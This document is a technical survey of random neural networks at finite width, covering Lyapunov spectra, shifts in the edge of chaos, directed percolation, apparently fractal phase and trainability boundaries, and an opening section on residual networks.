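The finite-depth exponent (1/L) ln(|δ(L)|/|δ(0)|), measured in a single network of depth L, varies from network to network. In the linear example, its variance is ψ′(n/2)/(4L), or about 1/(2nL), by the formula that *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) gives for the largest exponent. At L = 2n, the standard deviation equals the magnitude of the infinite-depth exponent, 1/(2n). The infinite-depth exponent is negative, but the finite-depth exponent is positive, meaning that the difference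 between two inputs has grown, in about 41 per cent of networks at L = n/10, 24 per cent at L = n and 1 per cent at L = 10n.

According to *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015), finite-depth exponents across the spectrum should behave like independent Gaussians when the gaps between them are large compared with their fluctuations. For the two largest exponents of the linear network, this again requires L to be much larger than 2n. Most practical networks have fewer layers than neurons per layer, so they are too shallow to meet this condition.

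The finite-depth exponent also varies between inputs to the same network, because the slopes φ′ depend on the signal. Caesar finds that about two fifths of the variance of the log-distance is common to all pairs of inputs in a network. Averaging over many pairs in one network removes only the other three fifths, so measuring the exponent accurately at moderate depth requires several networks.

Finite-depth exponents also depend on whether the difference being followed is random or chosen to grow the most. In a wide linear layer with σ_w² = 1, a random difference keeps its length, but a difference in the most sensitive direction doubles. Over ten layers, the largest possible growth is a factor of about 5.3, according to a known formula for products of wide Gaussian matrices. This is a rate of 0.17 per layer, and it falls only slowly to the true exponent as layers are added. A network of moderate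 depth can therefore have an exponent near zero and still be sensitive to a perturbation chosen to do harm.

### Full spectra of random recurrent networks

In recurrent networks that reuse their weights, depth is the number of time steps. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, who calculated the largest exponent of their network in 1988, described calculating the whole distribution of exponents as an open problem. Two papers from October 2026 calculate this distribution for wide networks.

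*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) begins with an identity that holds at any width. The number of exponents below a threshold s equals the trace of a matrix that projects onto the corresponding directions. Subtracting s from every exponent makes these directions decay and the others grow. If a vector w is then added to the perturbation at one moment, only one history of the perturbation dies away in both the distant past and the distant future. In that history, w cancels the growing part of the perturbation, and only the decaying part of w remains just afterwards. The projection matrix maps w to this remainder.

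Clark then uses the cavity method to calculate the trace for large n, but does not prove the result. The calculation requires a small regularising term, and Clark assumes that one can take the width to infinity before removing it. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the first derivation in 100 minutes of independent work, and Clark later found a simpler one with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The result reproduces earlier findings. For σ_w < 1, it gives the exponents that follow from the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. If the network also runs in discrete steps and keeps none of its old state, the exponents obey the triangle law of Isopi and Newman, so reusing the weights does not change the limiting spectrum of a linear network. In the chaotic phase of that discrete network, the largest exponent is ½ ln χ₁, as in a feedforward network. Clark also found that the full spectrum closely matched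 simulations of 4,096 neurons at σ_w = 3 and 5. The number of positive exponents is proportional to n, so a larger network is chaotic in proportionally more directions.

Wang and Dai (2026) also treat finite times in *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*. They define finite-time exponents through the singular values of the matrix that carries a perturbation from time 0 to time T, and derive an equation for a slightly smoothed version of the fraction of exponents above any threshold. At T = 4 and n = 1,024, the predicted fraction differed from simulation by less than 0.006 at all three weight scales they tested. For the long-time spectrum, the largest discrepancy was below 0.018. They fixed one of these predictions, for σ_w = 2.5, before running the simulations they compared it with. Small fractions are harder to predict, and in one test the relative error reached 23 per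 cent.

They also isolated the effect of memory. They drove a linear system with a recorded history of slopes φ′, then replayed the history three times faster, which leaves the distribution of slopes at any one moment unchanged. With σ_w = 1.3 and 4,096 neurons, the average number of positive exponents fell from 10 to 2.5. A theory that uses only the distribution at one moment, as the formula for χ₁ does, could not predict the drop.

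Wang and Dai describe accuracy that is uniform in time as a separate question. Proving it would require controlling large width, long time and the vanishing regularising term together. It would also require justifying the replacement of the real network's slopes, which depend on its weights, with independent histories drawn from dynamical mean-field theory. Simulations support this replacement at the sizes and times tested, but no proof covers long times.

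### Finite distances and finite depths

A Lyapunov exponent describes the growth of infinitesimal differences, so it may not predict what happens to inputs a finite distance apart. On the edge of chaos at infinite width, the exponent is exactly zero, but inputs still become more similar with depth because of the curvature of tanh, which the linear equation for δ omits. In the chaotic phase, a positive exponent shows that nearby inputs separate, but not what their correlation will eventually be.

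Stability against infinitesimal differences does not guarantee stability against finite ones either. Clark mentions networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses. In some of these networks, tiny perturbations die out, but removing a single spike sends the network onto a different path.

Even an exact value of λ does not bound the error at a given depth. The law of large numbers allows the logarithm of the distance to deviate from Lλ by any amount that grows more slowly than L. At layer 100, a deviation of √L would change the distance by a factor of 22,000. A tighter bound requires knowing how fast the influence of earlier layers fades. The overlap argument for tanh gives a rate, but it is too small to be useful. In the worked example with n = 100, the overlap it guarantees is less than 10⁻⁶⁷ per layer, although in simulations the signal size settles within a few layers. This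 fast settling comes from averaging over many neurons in each layer, so a usable bound would have to rely on large width again.

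## Does finite width move the edge of chaos?

Finite width does move the edge of chaos in a typical network. Caesar calculates that a tanh network of width n with a bias variance of 0.05 becomes critical at a weight variance about 8/n above the mean-field value. The shift is 0.12 for n = 64 but less than 0.01 for n = 1,000. The average over many networks becomes critical slightly below the mean-field value, which explains most of an earlier disagreement about whether there is a shift at all. Simulations support the calculation, but nobody has proved it.

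### No shift in the expansions, a shift in the simulations

In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) ask whether finite width moves the critical point. They treat a random network as a statistical field theory, much as Crisanti and Sompolinsky do, and expand the correlation between one input's signals at different layers in powers of depth over width. The corrections changed the depth scale over which this correlation decays, but the scale still diverged at the same weight variance. They say the result should be "regarded with skepticism" because their expansion converges only on the ordered side of the edge and breaks down at the critical point.

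They had expected a shift, partly because of an experiment in *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021), from which they read a critical weight variance of about 1.55 for tanh networks of width 784, compared with 1.76 at infinite width. But the experiment measured accuracy on MNIST after 15 epochs of training, not how signals propagate in an untrained network. The gap is also about twenty times larger than Caesar's shift at this width, and in the opposite direction.

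Terin (2025), in *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields*, uses a field theory with a symmetry borrowed from electromagnetism and also finds the critical condition unchanged "at the order considered", but allows that higher orders may move it. In a simulation of networks with 40 layers of 200 neurons and no biases, small differences stopped shrinking close to χ₁ = 1. This test was too coarse to detect a shift. For ReLU, Caesar's formula puts the critical weight variance at 2.025 instead of 2. For tanh at σ_w² = 1, the signal is still shrinking over the first 40 layers, which reduces the differences by a few per cent per layer, while finite width reduces them by only about a quarter of one per cent.

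Other simulations did find a shift. Tamai and colleagues estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent of tanh networks by following a small difference through 100,000 layers at σ_b² = 0.09. In narrow networks the exponent was negative at every weight variance they tried, so these networks had no chaotic phase. In wider networks it became positive at a weight variance that approached the mean-field value as the width grew.

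In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) followed a single input through 3,000-layer tanh networks without biases. They recorded "avalanches", runs of layers in which the signal stays above its initial strength, whose lengths and sizes should follow power laws at a critical point. To get the cleanest power laws, they had to raise the weights slightly above the mean-field value, by amounts ranging from 0.03 at width 25 to 0.001 at width 1,000. These amounts are close to the excess of about 1/n that keeps the typical norm of a single signal constant, but they do not show how the distance between two inputs changes.

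### Identical signals as an absorbing state

Tamai and colleagues approach the problem through the statistical physics of absorbing states, which a system can enter but not leave. In a model epidemic with no infection from outside, for example, the state in which nobody is ill is absorbing. Two signals that have become identical are also in an absorbing state, and pairs of inputs reach this state in the ordered phase.

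Near the edge of chaos, the infinite-width recursion for the dissimilarity ε = 1 − c becomes

dε/dL = γ(σ_w − σ_c)ε − κε²,

where σ_c is the critical value of σ_w, γ is a constant and κ is the curvature coefficient from the worked example. The simplest epidemic models obey the same equation, with ε as the infected fraction of the population. In the chaotic phase, it gives a steady dissimilarity proportional to σ_w − σ_c, and on both sides of the edge a depth scale proportional to 1/|σ_w − σ_c|. Tamai and colleagues derive both laws from the infinite-width recursion for tanh-like activation functions.

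For finite networks they rely on simulation and a plausible guess. In their simulations of the worked example, the dissimilarity of two perpendicular inputs, averaged over 10,000 networks at each width, had the form f(L/n)/n. To explain this, they add a term to the equation:

dε/dL = −(μ/n)ε − κε².

The new term must vanish at ε = 0, since that state is absorbing at any width, and they expect the leading correction for a wide network to be of order 1/n. The equation reproduces the observed scaling, because substituting ε = r/n and L = sn gives dr/ds = −μr − κr², which does not contain n.

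For inputs that start far apart, the solution approaches

ε ≈ μ / (nκ(e^(μL/n) − 1)).

When L is small compared with n/μ, this reduces to the mean-field law 1/(κL). For larger L, the decay is exponential. Tamai and colleagues fitted μ to the simulations at n = 400 and got about 0.66. They thought μ would be difficult to derive, because at finite width the equations for signal sizes and inner products also involve higher cumulants. For a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives an average dissimilarity of 0.030, while mean-field theory predicts 0.043. At 300 layers, the mean-field prediction is about three times the formula's value.

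ReLU networks behave similarly, with ε of the form f(L/n)/n² and a fitted μ of about 0.27.

### Directed percolation in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, each position exchanges information only with its neighbours. Two signals can therefore be identical in one region and different in another, and the differences can spread from one position to the next. Tamai and colleagues describe this spread at the critical point, in networks with infinitely many channels, by adding a diffusion term to the equation for ε.

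With few channels, the dissimilarity also fluctuates from place to place. Tamai and colleagues argue that the network then belongs to the universality class of directed percolation, a model of water seeping down through rock whose pores are open or blocked at random. At the critical point, the dissimilarity should fall like L^(−0.16) in a one-dimensional network and L^(−0.45) in a two-dimensional one, much more slowly than the 1/L that mean-field theory predicts.

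They tested this on one-dimensional networks with 400 positions and 10 channels, and on two-dimensional ones with 5 channels. When they rescaled the data with the known exponents of directed percolation, the curves for different weight scales roughly coincided. This required setting the critical σ_w to 1.408 and 1.404, above the mean-field value of 1.396. Finite networks therefore seem to need larger weights here too, although the values come from matching curves by eye, and the match is imperfect slightly below the critical point.

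The theoretical argument for directed percolation has a gap, so for now the case rests on the simulations. Directed percolation requires fluctuations proportional to √ε, which is normal for models made of discrete particles. But in a smooth network, the difference between two very similar signals obeys a linear equation, so halving it in one layer halves it in all later layers. Fluctuations in ε should then be proportional to ε.

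### The distance as a random walk

Caesar calculates what Tamai and colleagues had left open, at least for fully connected networks and nearby inputs. Let d²(ℓ) be the variance of the difference between the two pre-activations at a neuron of layer ℓ, given the earlier layers. For Gaussian weights,

d²(ℓ+1) / d²(ℓ) = σ_w² · (1/n) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j²,

where η_j is the difference at neuron j, rescaled to variance 1. At infinite width this ratio is χ₁. At finite width the average over neurons fluctuates, so the logarithm of d² is a sum of random steps, one per layer, which makes it a random walk.

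The mean step is smaller than ln χ₁ because the logarithm penalises a low average more than it rewards a high one. Write the average as its expected value times 1 + u, where u has mean zero. Then ln(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, so the mean step falls short by half the variance of u. That variance is

(1/n) · (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1).

The 3 is the fourth moment of the Gaussian η_j. E[φ′⁴] is at least E[φ′²]², so the bracket is at least 2 and this effect lowers the mean step by at least 1/n for every activation function.

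There are smaller contributions of the same order. The signal size varies around its steady value, which changes the slopes φ′. The difference between the inputs can also line up partly with the signal itself, so that it is largest at the neurons where tanh is flattest. Adding everything up, Caesar obtains

mean step = ln χ₁ + a₁/n,  variance gained per layer = b₁/n,

with explicit formulas for both coefficients. For linear and leaky ReLU networks, the formula for a₁ reproduces the 1/n corrections to the exponent given in the previous section. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68, of which the logarithm of the fluctuating average contributes about −1.51.

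A typical network preserves small distances when the mean step is zero, which requires ln χ₁ = 1.68/n and therefore larger weights. Larger weights stretch small differences more, but they also enlarge the signal and push more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh. As a result, ln χ₁ rises by only about 0.21 per unit of σ_w² at this bias variance, so σ_w² must increase by about 1.68/(0.21n) ≈ 8/n.

| Width | First-order shift in σ_w² | Typical squared distance after 100 layers on the mean-field edge |
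|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 0.96 |

The last column takes the initial squared distance as 1, which mean-field theory predicts will not change.

The formula also suggests why narrow networks have no chaotic phase. When the weights are large, most neurons sit on the flat parts of tanh, and the average over a layer depends on the few that don't. For large σ_w, the mean step is roughly ln(0.53σ_w) − 1.9σ_w/n, which is never positive if n is below about 10. A first-order formula is not accurate for so few neurons, but at any fixed width, large enough weights saturate every neuron and make distances shrink again.

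Near the end of the edge at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, the shift no longer scales as 1/n. Without biases, ln χ₁ grows only like (σ_w² − 1)²/3, and setting this equal to a multiple of 1/n puts the critical σ_w² at a distance of order 1/√n from 1. Caesar gives critical values of 1.31 for n = 64 and 1.13 for n = 256, whereas a single signal keeps its typical norm when σ_w² is about 1.016 and 1.004, respectively.

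### Checks against simulation

To test the predicted shift, Caesar simulated networks of widths 16 to 1,024 and looked for the weight variance at which the mean step changes sign. From n = 256 upwards, the shift agreed with the formula within the statistical error. At n = 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, it was 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12. The relative difference fell like 1/n, as expected if it comes from the next term in the expansion. Caesar has no closed formula for that term but provides software that finds the critical point numerically.

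The expansion assumes that the signal size settles within far fewer than n layers. At n = 16 and a steady signal size of 0.02, where this fails, the simulated value of a₁ was −0.64 instead of −1.02. At widths of 64 and 256, theory and simulation differed by at most about 2 per cent for signal sizes between 0.02 and 1.

The theory agrees less well with simulations when the weights are random orthogonal matrices. In that case, only the activation function makes the distance fluctuate, and Caesar's theory gives a₁ = −0.51 for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05. As predicted, the simulated shift was smaller than with Gaussian weights, by a factor of about four. But the simulated drifts and shifts were 13 to 18 per cent below the theory, and Caesar could not find the cause. It may be that the theory treats single neurons as exactly Gaussian, although with orthogonal weights they deviate from this by order 1/n.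 A deviation of that size can affect a₁, and the discrepancy would then persist however wide the network is. Independent non-Gaussian weights should also change a₁ for tanh, but Caesar did not calculate by how much.

Gradients have the same critical point as distances, and Caesar proves the identity behind this. Over a stack of layers, one matrix J carries small differences forwards, and its transpose carries gradients backwards. The two matrices have the same singular values, so a random vector has the same distribution of growth factors in both directions, at any width and for any weights. Unlike the derivation by Schoenholz and colleagues, the proof does not assume that the two passes use independent weights, but it does require the gradient at the output to point in a random direction, independent of the network. In simulations at n = 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, the median squared gradient 96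 layers below the output was 0.08 of its output value on the mean-field edge and 0.83 on the finite-width edge.

The random walk may also explain the avalanches. The probability that a walk without drift stays above its starting point for at least m steps falls like m^(−1/2). This gives power laws with exponents of 3/2 for avalanche duration and 4/3 for size. Ghavasieh and colleagues estimated 1.53 and 1.34 for wide networks and likened the avalanches to Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its magnetisation changes.

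### Why the averages gave a different answer

Rare networks in which the distance has grown can dominate the average of d². If the random walk were exactly Gaussian, the average would grow at the rate ln χ₁ + (a₁ + b₁/2)/n. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, b₁ is 3.99, so on the mean-field edge the average grows by about 0.32/n per layer while the typical value shrinks by 1.68/n. To keep the average constant, the weight variance must be about 1.5/n below the mean-field value. At n = 64, the average is critical near 1.74 and the typical network near 1.90, on either side of the mean-field edge at 1.76. The figure for the average is rough because it depends on the tail of the distribution. In Caesar's simulations at widths of 64 and above, the average grew on the mean-field edge.

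This explains why simulations of single networks found the transition at larger weights. The expansions describe averages, but they did not find the small downward shift either. To see why, suppose that mean-field theory gives a decay rate x per layer in the ordered phase, while the true average decays at the rate x − k/n for some positive k. The true depth scale is

1/(x − k/n) = 1/x + k/(nx²) + …

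The critical point has moved to x = k/n, but every term on the right diverges at x = 0, so any finite number of terms still puts the critical point at x = 0. The series converges only for x > k/n.

Terin's formula for a linear network seems to be a case of this. The denominator of its finite-width correction is the square of the leading term's denominator, so the correction diverges faster than the leading term at the mean-field critical point, although Terin describes the correction as regular there. If these two terms are the start of such a series, the critical point of the average has moved to a lower weight variance.

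Tamai and colleagues also averaged over networks, yet their average dissimilarity fell faster than mean-field theory predicts. The term −κε² matters here because their inputs started far apart. Fluctuations make the average of ε² larger than the square of the average, by a fraction of about b₁L/(3n) under the random walk. Since ε is close to 1/(κL), the additional loss per layer is about b₁ε/(3n), which has the same form as their fitted term. Coefficients interpolated from Caesar's tables, with an allowance for the slow growth of the average, give a μ of about 1.1 while L is small compared with n. When L is much larger than n, most of the average comes from rare networks whose random walk has not fallen, and the decay rate drops to about a₁²/(2b₁n), or 0.4/n. The fitted value of 0.66 lies between the two. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that μ is not a true constant.

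### What a theorem would need

The 8/n shift comes from a first-order calculation that is valid under a stated condition. Simulations confirm the shift, but no one has proved a bound on the terms the calculation leaves out. Part of the groundwork for a proof is done, since the Lyapunov exponent of a tanh network with Gaussian weights and positive bias variance is known to exist at every width.

For Gaussian weights, the problem also reduces to two numbers per layer: the signal size Q and the correlation r between the signal and the small difference. The distribution of the next layer's pair depends only on the current pair. The Lyapunov exponent is half the mean step, averaged over the long-run distribution of Q and r. With tanh and positive bias variance, both numbers stay within fixed bounds.

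A proof would have to show that this long-run distribution concentrates around Q = q* and r = 0, with the variances Caesar calculates and errors of order 1/n². This requires the influence of earlier layers to fade at a rate that does not depend on n. Near the steady state, the recursion shrinks deviations of Q and r, and Bernstein's inequality shows that large excursions are very rare. The proof would still have to rule out a second steady state where the pair could get stuck after such an excursion. It would also have to treat the logarithm separately in the rare layers where the average over neurons is close to zero.

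If the remaining error in the mean step were at most a constant divided by n², the critical weight variance would also be known to within order 1/n², because ln χ₁ increases with σ_w² at a positive rate. The constant would grow without limit towards the end of the edge at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. The theorem would also have to apply only near the edge, since very large weights can make the exponent negative again.

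Even then, the result would apply only to infinitesimal distances in the limit of infinite depth. After L = n layers at σ_b² = 0.05, finite width has lowered the logarithm of the squared distance by 1.7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. An estimate of the edge from a single pair of inputs at that depth would have a standard error of about 9/n in weight variance, slightly larger than the shift in the edge.

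## Is the boundary between order and chaos fractal in finite networks?

The boundary between order and chaos in a finite network is not strictly fractal, at least for the usual activation functions. For a given set of random weights and a finite number of layers, it consists of ordinary smooth curves. However, these curves can be so long and tangled that they look fractal at every scale a computer can resolve. D'Inverno and colleagues measured the dimension of such a boundary in simulated networks as 1.8 to 1.9, compared with 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area.

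### The experiment

D'Inverno and colleagues repeated the experiment behind their phase maps with 100 neurons per layer instead of 1,000, keeping the erf activation and 1,000 layers. They used the same random draws at every grid point, so moving to another point only rescales the weights and biases. They classified a grid point as chaotic if the squared distance between the two signals in the last layer exceeded a threshold τ, and as ordered otherwise.

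The boundary would be a smooth curve at infinite width, but at width 100 each magnification revealed new detail. D'Inverno and colleagues point out that fractals often arise from iterating a nonlinear map, which is roughly what a deep network does.

They measured the detail by box counting, which lays a grid of square boxes over the picture and counts the boxes that contain a piece of the boundary. Halving the side of the boxes doubles the count for a smooth curve and quadruples it for a filled area. If halving multiplies the count by 2^Δ in the limit of very small boxes, Δ is the box dimension. To estimate Δ in practice, one plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the box size and fits a straight line.

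The fitted dimension was about 1.85 for fully connected networks, so halving the box width multiplied the box count by about 3.6. The dimension was about 1.8 for convolutional networks and 1.9 for one type of Fourier-based matrix, though the estimates for that type varied much more between magnifications.

D'Inverno and colleagues also tested the backward pass, in networks with 400 layers of 50 neurons. They backpropagated the gradients of two random linear functions of the output to the first layer and measured the distance between the resulting gradients. The boundary had a dimension of about 1.6. They know of no mean-field theory for this experiment, but the existing rule for gradients covers it, because backpropagation is linear and the difference between two gradients is itself a gradient.

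### Why the boundary is smooth at finite depth

At finite depth, the boundary is not fractal. This follows from a standard fact about analytic functions, which D'Inverno and colleagues do not use. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. Erf and tanh are analytic, and so is anything built from them by finitely many sums and products. With the random draws fixed, the final squared distance is therefore an analytic function of σ_w and σ_b. It is zero at σ_w = 0 and positive elsewhere, so it is not constant. In any bounded region, the points where such a function equals τ form finitely many smooth arcs and isolated points, and their box dimension is at most 1.

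ReLU networks have the same property, because their final distance is piecewise polynomial. For an activation function that is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, Sard's theorem guarantees smooth curves for almost every threshold.

This argument does not limit the number of arcs. In the chaotic phase, a small change in σ_w alters the signal in every layer, and the effect grows by a factor of about e^λ per layer, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. After L layers, a change in σ_w of only about e^(−λL) can therefore noticeably change the final distance, so the finest detail is about that size.

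For erf with σ_b = 1, the edge of chaos is at σ_w ≈ 1.65 in mean-field theory, and the main 1/n correction moves it to about 1.69 at width 100. The same rough calculation gives the following values for 1,000 layers.

| σ_w | Lyapunov exponent | Finest detail in σ_w |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 1.75 | 0.021 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.80 | 0.039 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

At σ_w = 1.75, the boundary could look rough over about nine orders of magnitude in scale before it looked smooth. At σ_w = 1.80, the finest detail is smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

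Just above the edge, two signals can come very close together, separate and come close again. A tiny change in σ_w shifts the timing, so the signals may be either close or far apart at the last layer. This also helps explain why the final distance crosses the threshold so often there. Zhou and Lai, in *On Synchronization With Positive Conditional Lyapunov Exponents*, found this alternation between closeness and separation in pairs of chaotic maps driven by the same signal.

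Adding layers without limit probably doesn't make the boundary fractal either, provided each layer has new weights. The Lyapunov exponent λ is then the same for almost every draw of the weights, so it depends only on the two settings. The distribution of a layer's output varies smoothly with those settings, so the line λ = 0 should be smooth too, although no one seems to have proved this. A picture drawn with a fixed threshold on the distance never settles on the chaotic side, because the distance keeps fluctuating from layer to layer.

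Classical fractals such as the Mandelbrot set come from repeating one map forever, with no new randomness to average over. *On Dynamics of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks with Conductance Based Synapses* (2007) cites work showing that even for one-dimensional maps, the parameters that give chaos can form a fractal set. A recurrent network that reuses its weights might therefore have a fractal boundary in the limit of infinite time.

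### What the measured dimensions show

D'Inverno and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the largest dimension they found. They explain that extreme thresholds make the boundary either cover the whole picture or disappear, so some choice is necessary. But the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

This choice raises a further problem, which they do not discuss. In the chaotic phase, the squared distance between two signals fluctuates around a steady value, by at least 14 per cent in a single layer of 100 neurons. If the threshold is close to that value in some part of the phase, and the finest detail is smaller than a pixel, neighbouring pixels there fall above or below the threshold almost at random. The edges between them then fill the area, and box counting gives a dimension near 2. Selecting the threshold that gives the largest dimension favours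 this case, in which the estimate describes noise inside the chaotic phase rather than the boundary between the phases.

The gradient pictures also cover a short range of scales. They had 300 × 300 pixels, which leaves about 2.5 decades between one pixel and the whole image, whereas a mathematical fractal needs the same scaling over infinitely many decades. Avnir, Biham and colleagues, in *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, surveyed 96 experimental reports of fractals in physics journals and found that the typical range was about 1.3 decades.

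Random sets with no fractal structure can pass such a test. In *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions*, Hamburger, Biham and Avnir scattered short rods along a line and found nearly straight box-counting plots over one to two decades. For 100 rods of length 0.0001 on a line of length 1, their formula gives an apparent dimension of about 0.14 for box sizes between the rod length and the typical gap, although the rods are ordinary intervals with dimension 1.

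Magnification extends the range of scales, and D'Inverno and colleagues found fairly similar dimensions at several magnifications for fully connected and convolutional networks. The estimate was always lowest in the least magnified image, which they attribute to coarse sampling blurring fine detail. A noisy band of finite width would produce the same pattern, since it looks like a line from far away and like a filled area close up. One could distinguish these explanations by sampling that region much more finely, or by continuing to magnify until the dimension falls back towards 1.

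The tangled detail also depends on the random draws. Another set would put the arcs elsewhere, but the fraction of networks that count as chaotic changes smoothly with σ_w and σ_b. At width 100 and depth 1,000, with σ_b = 1, a rough calculation suggests that different networks cross from order to chaos at values of σ_w within about 0.01 of each other. The experiment therefore does not contradict mean-field theory, which predicts where wide networks change phase but not the fine detail of the boundary for any one network.

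### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so two signals that come close enough become exactly equal and stay equal, even if the Lyapunov exponent is positive and the true signals would separate again. Zhou and Lai showed that this had misled earlier researchers, who had reported chaotic systems synchronising despite a positive exponent. When Zhou and Lai added a perturbation smaller than 10⁻³⁰ to the driving signal, the systems separated.

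Longa, Curado and Oliveira, in *Roundoff-induced Coalescence of Chaotic trajectories*, measured how long such a merger takes for a simple chaotic map with noise. The average time grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision. At one noise level, their fitted formula gives about 2,100 steps for seven digits and about two million for 16.

In the network experiment, this kind of merger should be rare near the edge. At width 100, after 1,000 layers, the logarithm of the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 8. The logarithm would have to fall by about 33 for the signals to merge in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. With 10,000 layers, the standard deviation would be about 25, and mergers would be common.

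Rounding can still make individual pixels unreliable. In the chaotic phase, a rounding error in an early layer grows like any other small difference, and it reaches the size of the signal once λL exceeds about 17 in single precision or 37 in double precision. At σ_w = 1.75, λL is about 21 after 1,000 layers, so a single-precision simulation would misclassify many pixels near the threshold. The proportion on each side would probably change little. Recomputing part of the grid in higher precision would show how much of the detail comes from rounding.

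### Fractal boundaries of trainability

D'Inverno and colleagues took the idea from experiments on training. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons for 500 or 1,000 steps at each point on a grid of learning rates, with a separate rate for each of the two layers of weights. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step. In the standard set-up, every grid point had the same initial weights and data, and each training step applied the same map to the weights. Repeating one map is closer to how the Mandelbrot set is generated than passing a signal through a feedforward network with new weights in each layer.

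The boundary between convergent and divergent training looked fractal over more than ten decades of scale. For each set-up, Sohl-Dickstein made about 50 pictures of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, doubling the magnification each time until rounding errors became visible. The median dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across the set-ups. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for signal propagation, because the range of scales is longer and a median does not favour high estimates. For analytic activation functions, though, the argument about finite depth also applies to any finite number of full-batch training steps, so these boundaries must become smooth at some scale. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal, such as where the first layer's learning rate is very small, so that only the output layer learns and training reduces to linear regression.

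In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) repeated the experiment with a small transformer of 95,973 parameters, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. One learning rate applied to the attention layers and the other to the rest of the network. Torkamandi considered Sohl-Dickstein's test for convergence too weak and also required a low, stable final loss. In one region, the boundary's dimension stayed between 1.96 and 1.98 as the grid spacing shrank from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹. In two other regions it was about 1.8 and 1.6. Values as high as 1.98 are difficult to distinguish from the 2 that pixel noise would give, so they are clearer evidence of extreme sensitivity to the learning rates than of fractal geometry.

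Much simpler systems can also have fractal boundaries. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, applied gradient descent to the one-variable function x² + a cos(2πx/w). Liu divided a range of learning rates into up to 2³² intervals and counted those where gradient descent converged at one end and diverged at the other. For a = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the boundary had a dimension of about 0.996, out of a maximum of 1. The dimension rose above zero close to a/w² = 1/(2π²), the value at which the function stops being convex, and Liu found no fractal behaviour below that value.

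*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proves that the convergence region has a fractal boundary for one family of problems, in which gradient descent is used to write a number as the inner product of two vectors, with a penalty on large vectors. After a symmetry of the problem is removed, the boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself. One training step stretches and folds a region of parameter space so that it covers itself three times, and repeating the step creates structure at ever smaller scales. The paper estimates the boundary's dimension numerically at 1.249. Without the penalty, the convergence region has a smooth boundary, apart from a set of starting points of measure zero.

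The theorem defines convergence by what happens after infinitely many steps of one fixed map. A feedforward network has finitely many layers, and its layers apply different maps, so the proof does not apply to the network's boundary between order and chaos.

### Fractals in input space

In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) keep the two variances fixed and instead vary the input over a d-dimensional sphere. In the infinite-width limit, the output is then a Gaussian random function on the sphere, and they prove a result about the dimension of the set of inputs where this function equals a given value.

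The answer depends on how fast the correlation between two outputs falls as the inputs move apart. If the activation function is irregular and two inputs have correlation 1 − t, the outputs of a network with one hidden layer have a correlation of about 1 − Ct^β, where β is below 1. Each further layer multiplies the exponent by β, so with L hidden layers it is β^L. Di Lillo and colleagues prove that the level set then has dimension d − β^L with positive probability. For the step function β is ½, so on an ordinary sphere (d = 2) the dimension is 1.5 with one hidden layer, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three.

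These fractals exist only at infinite width. A step-function network of finite width takes finitely many values, each on a region with straight edges (arcs of circles on the sphere), so the boundaries between regions have dimension d − 1. Width has the same role here as the number of steps in Liang and Montúfar's theorem.

For tanh and ReLU, Di Lillo and colleagues prove that the level sets have the ordinary dimension d − 1 at every depth, even at infinite width. Depth changes only their size. If the variances keep the signal size at 1, the expected size of the set where the output equals u is

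ω χ₁^(L/2) e^(−u²/2),

where ω is the surface area of a sphere of one dimension less. On an ordinary sphere, the expected length of the level curves therefore grows by a factor of √χ₁ per layer. In the ordered phase it shrinks to zero, and at the edge of chaos it stays constant. With χ₁ = 1.1, it is about 117 times the original length after 100 layers and about 5 × 10²⁰ times after 1,000. Curves of that length would look like a filled area under any box count a computer could perform, although their dimension is exactly 1.

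## How much carries over to residual networks and transformers?

Mean-field theory describes residual networks better than plain ones when each layer changes the signal only slightly. If each change has relative size 1/√L, where L is the depth, the theory's predictions provably hold even when the depth equals the width. Transformers are harder to describe because attention stays random at infinite width. The theorems cover simplified transformers, and the most detailed predictions for standard ones come from calculations rather than proofs.

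### Small steps instead of random factors

In a residual network, a skip connection carries the signal past each layer unchanged, and the layer (the "branch") adds its own output. With a branch scale γ and no biases,

z(ℓ+1) = z(ℓ) + γ W φ(z(ℓ)).

The new weights have mean zero and do not depend on z(ℓ), so at infinite width the two parts are uncorrelated and their signal sizes add:

q(ℓ+1) = q(ℓ) + γ² σ_w² E[φ(√q(ℓ) Z)²].

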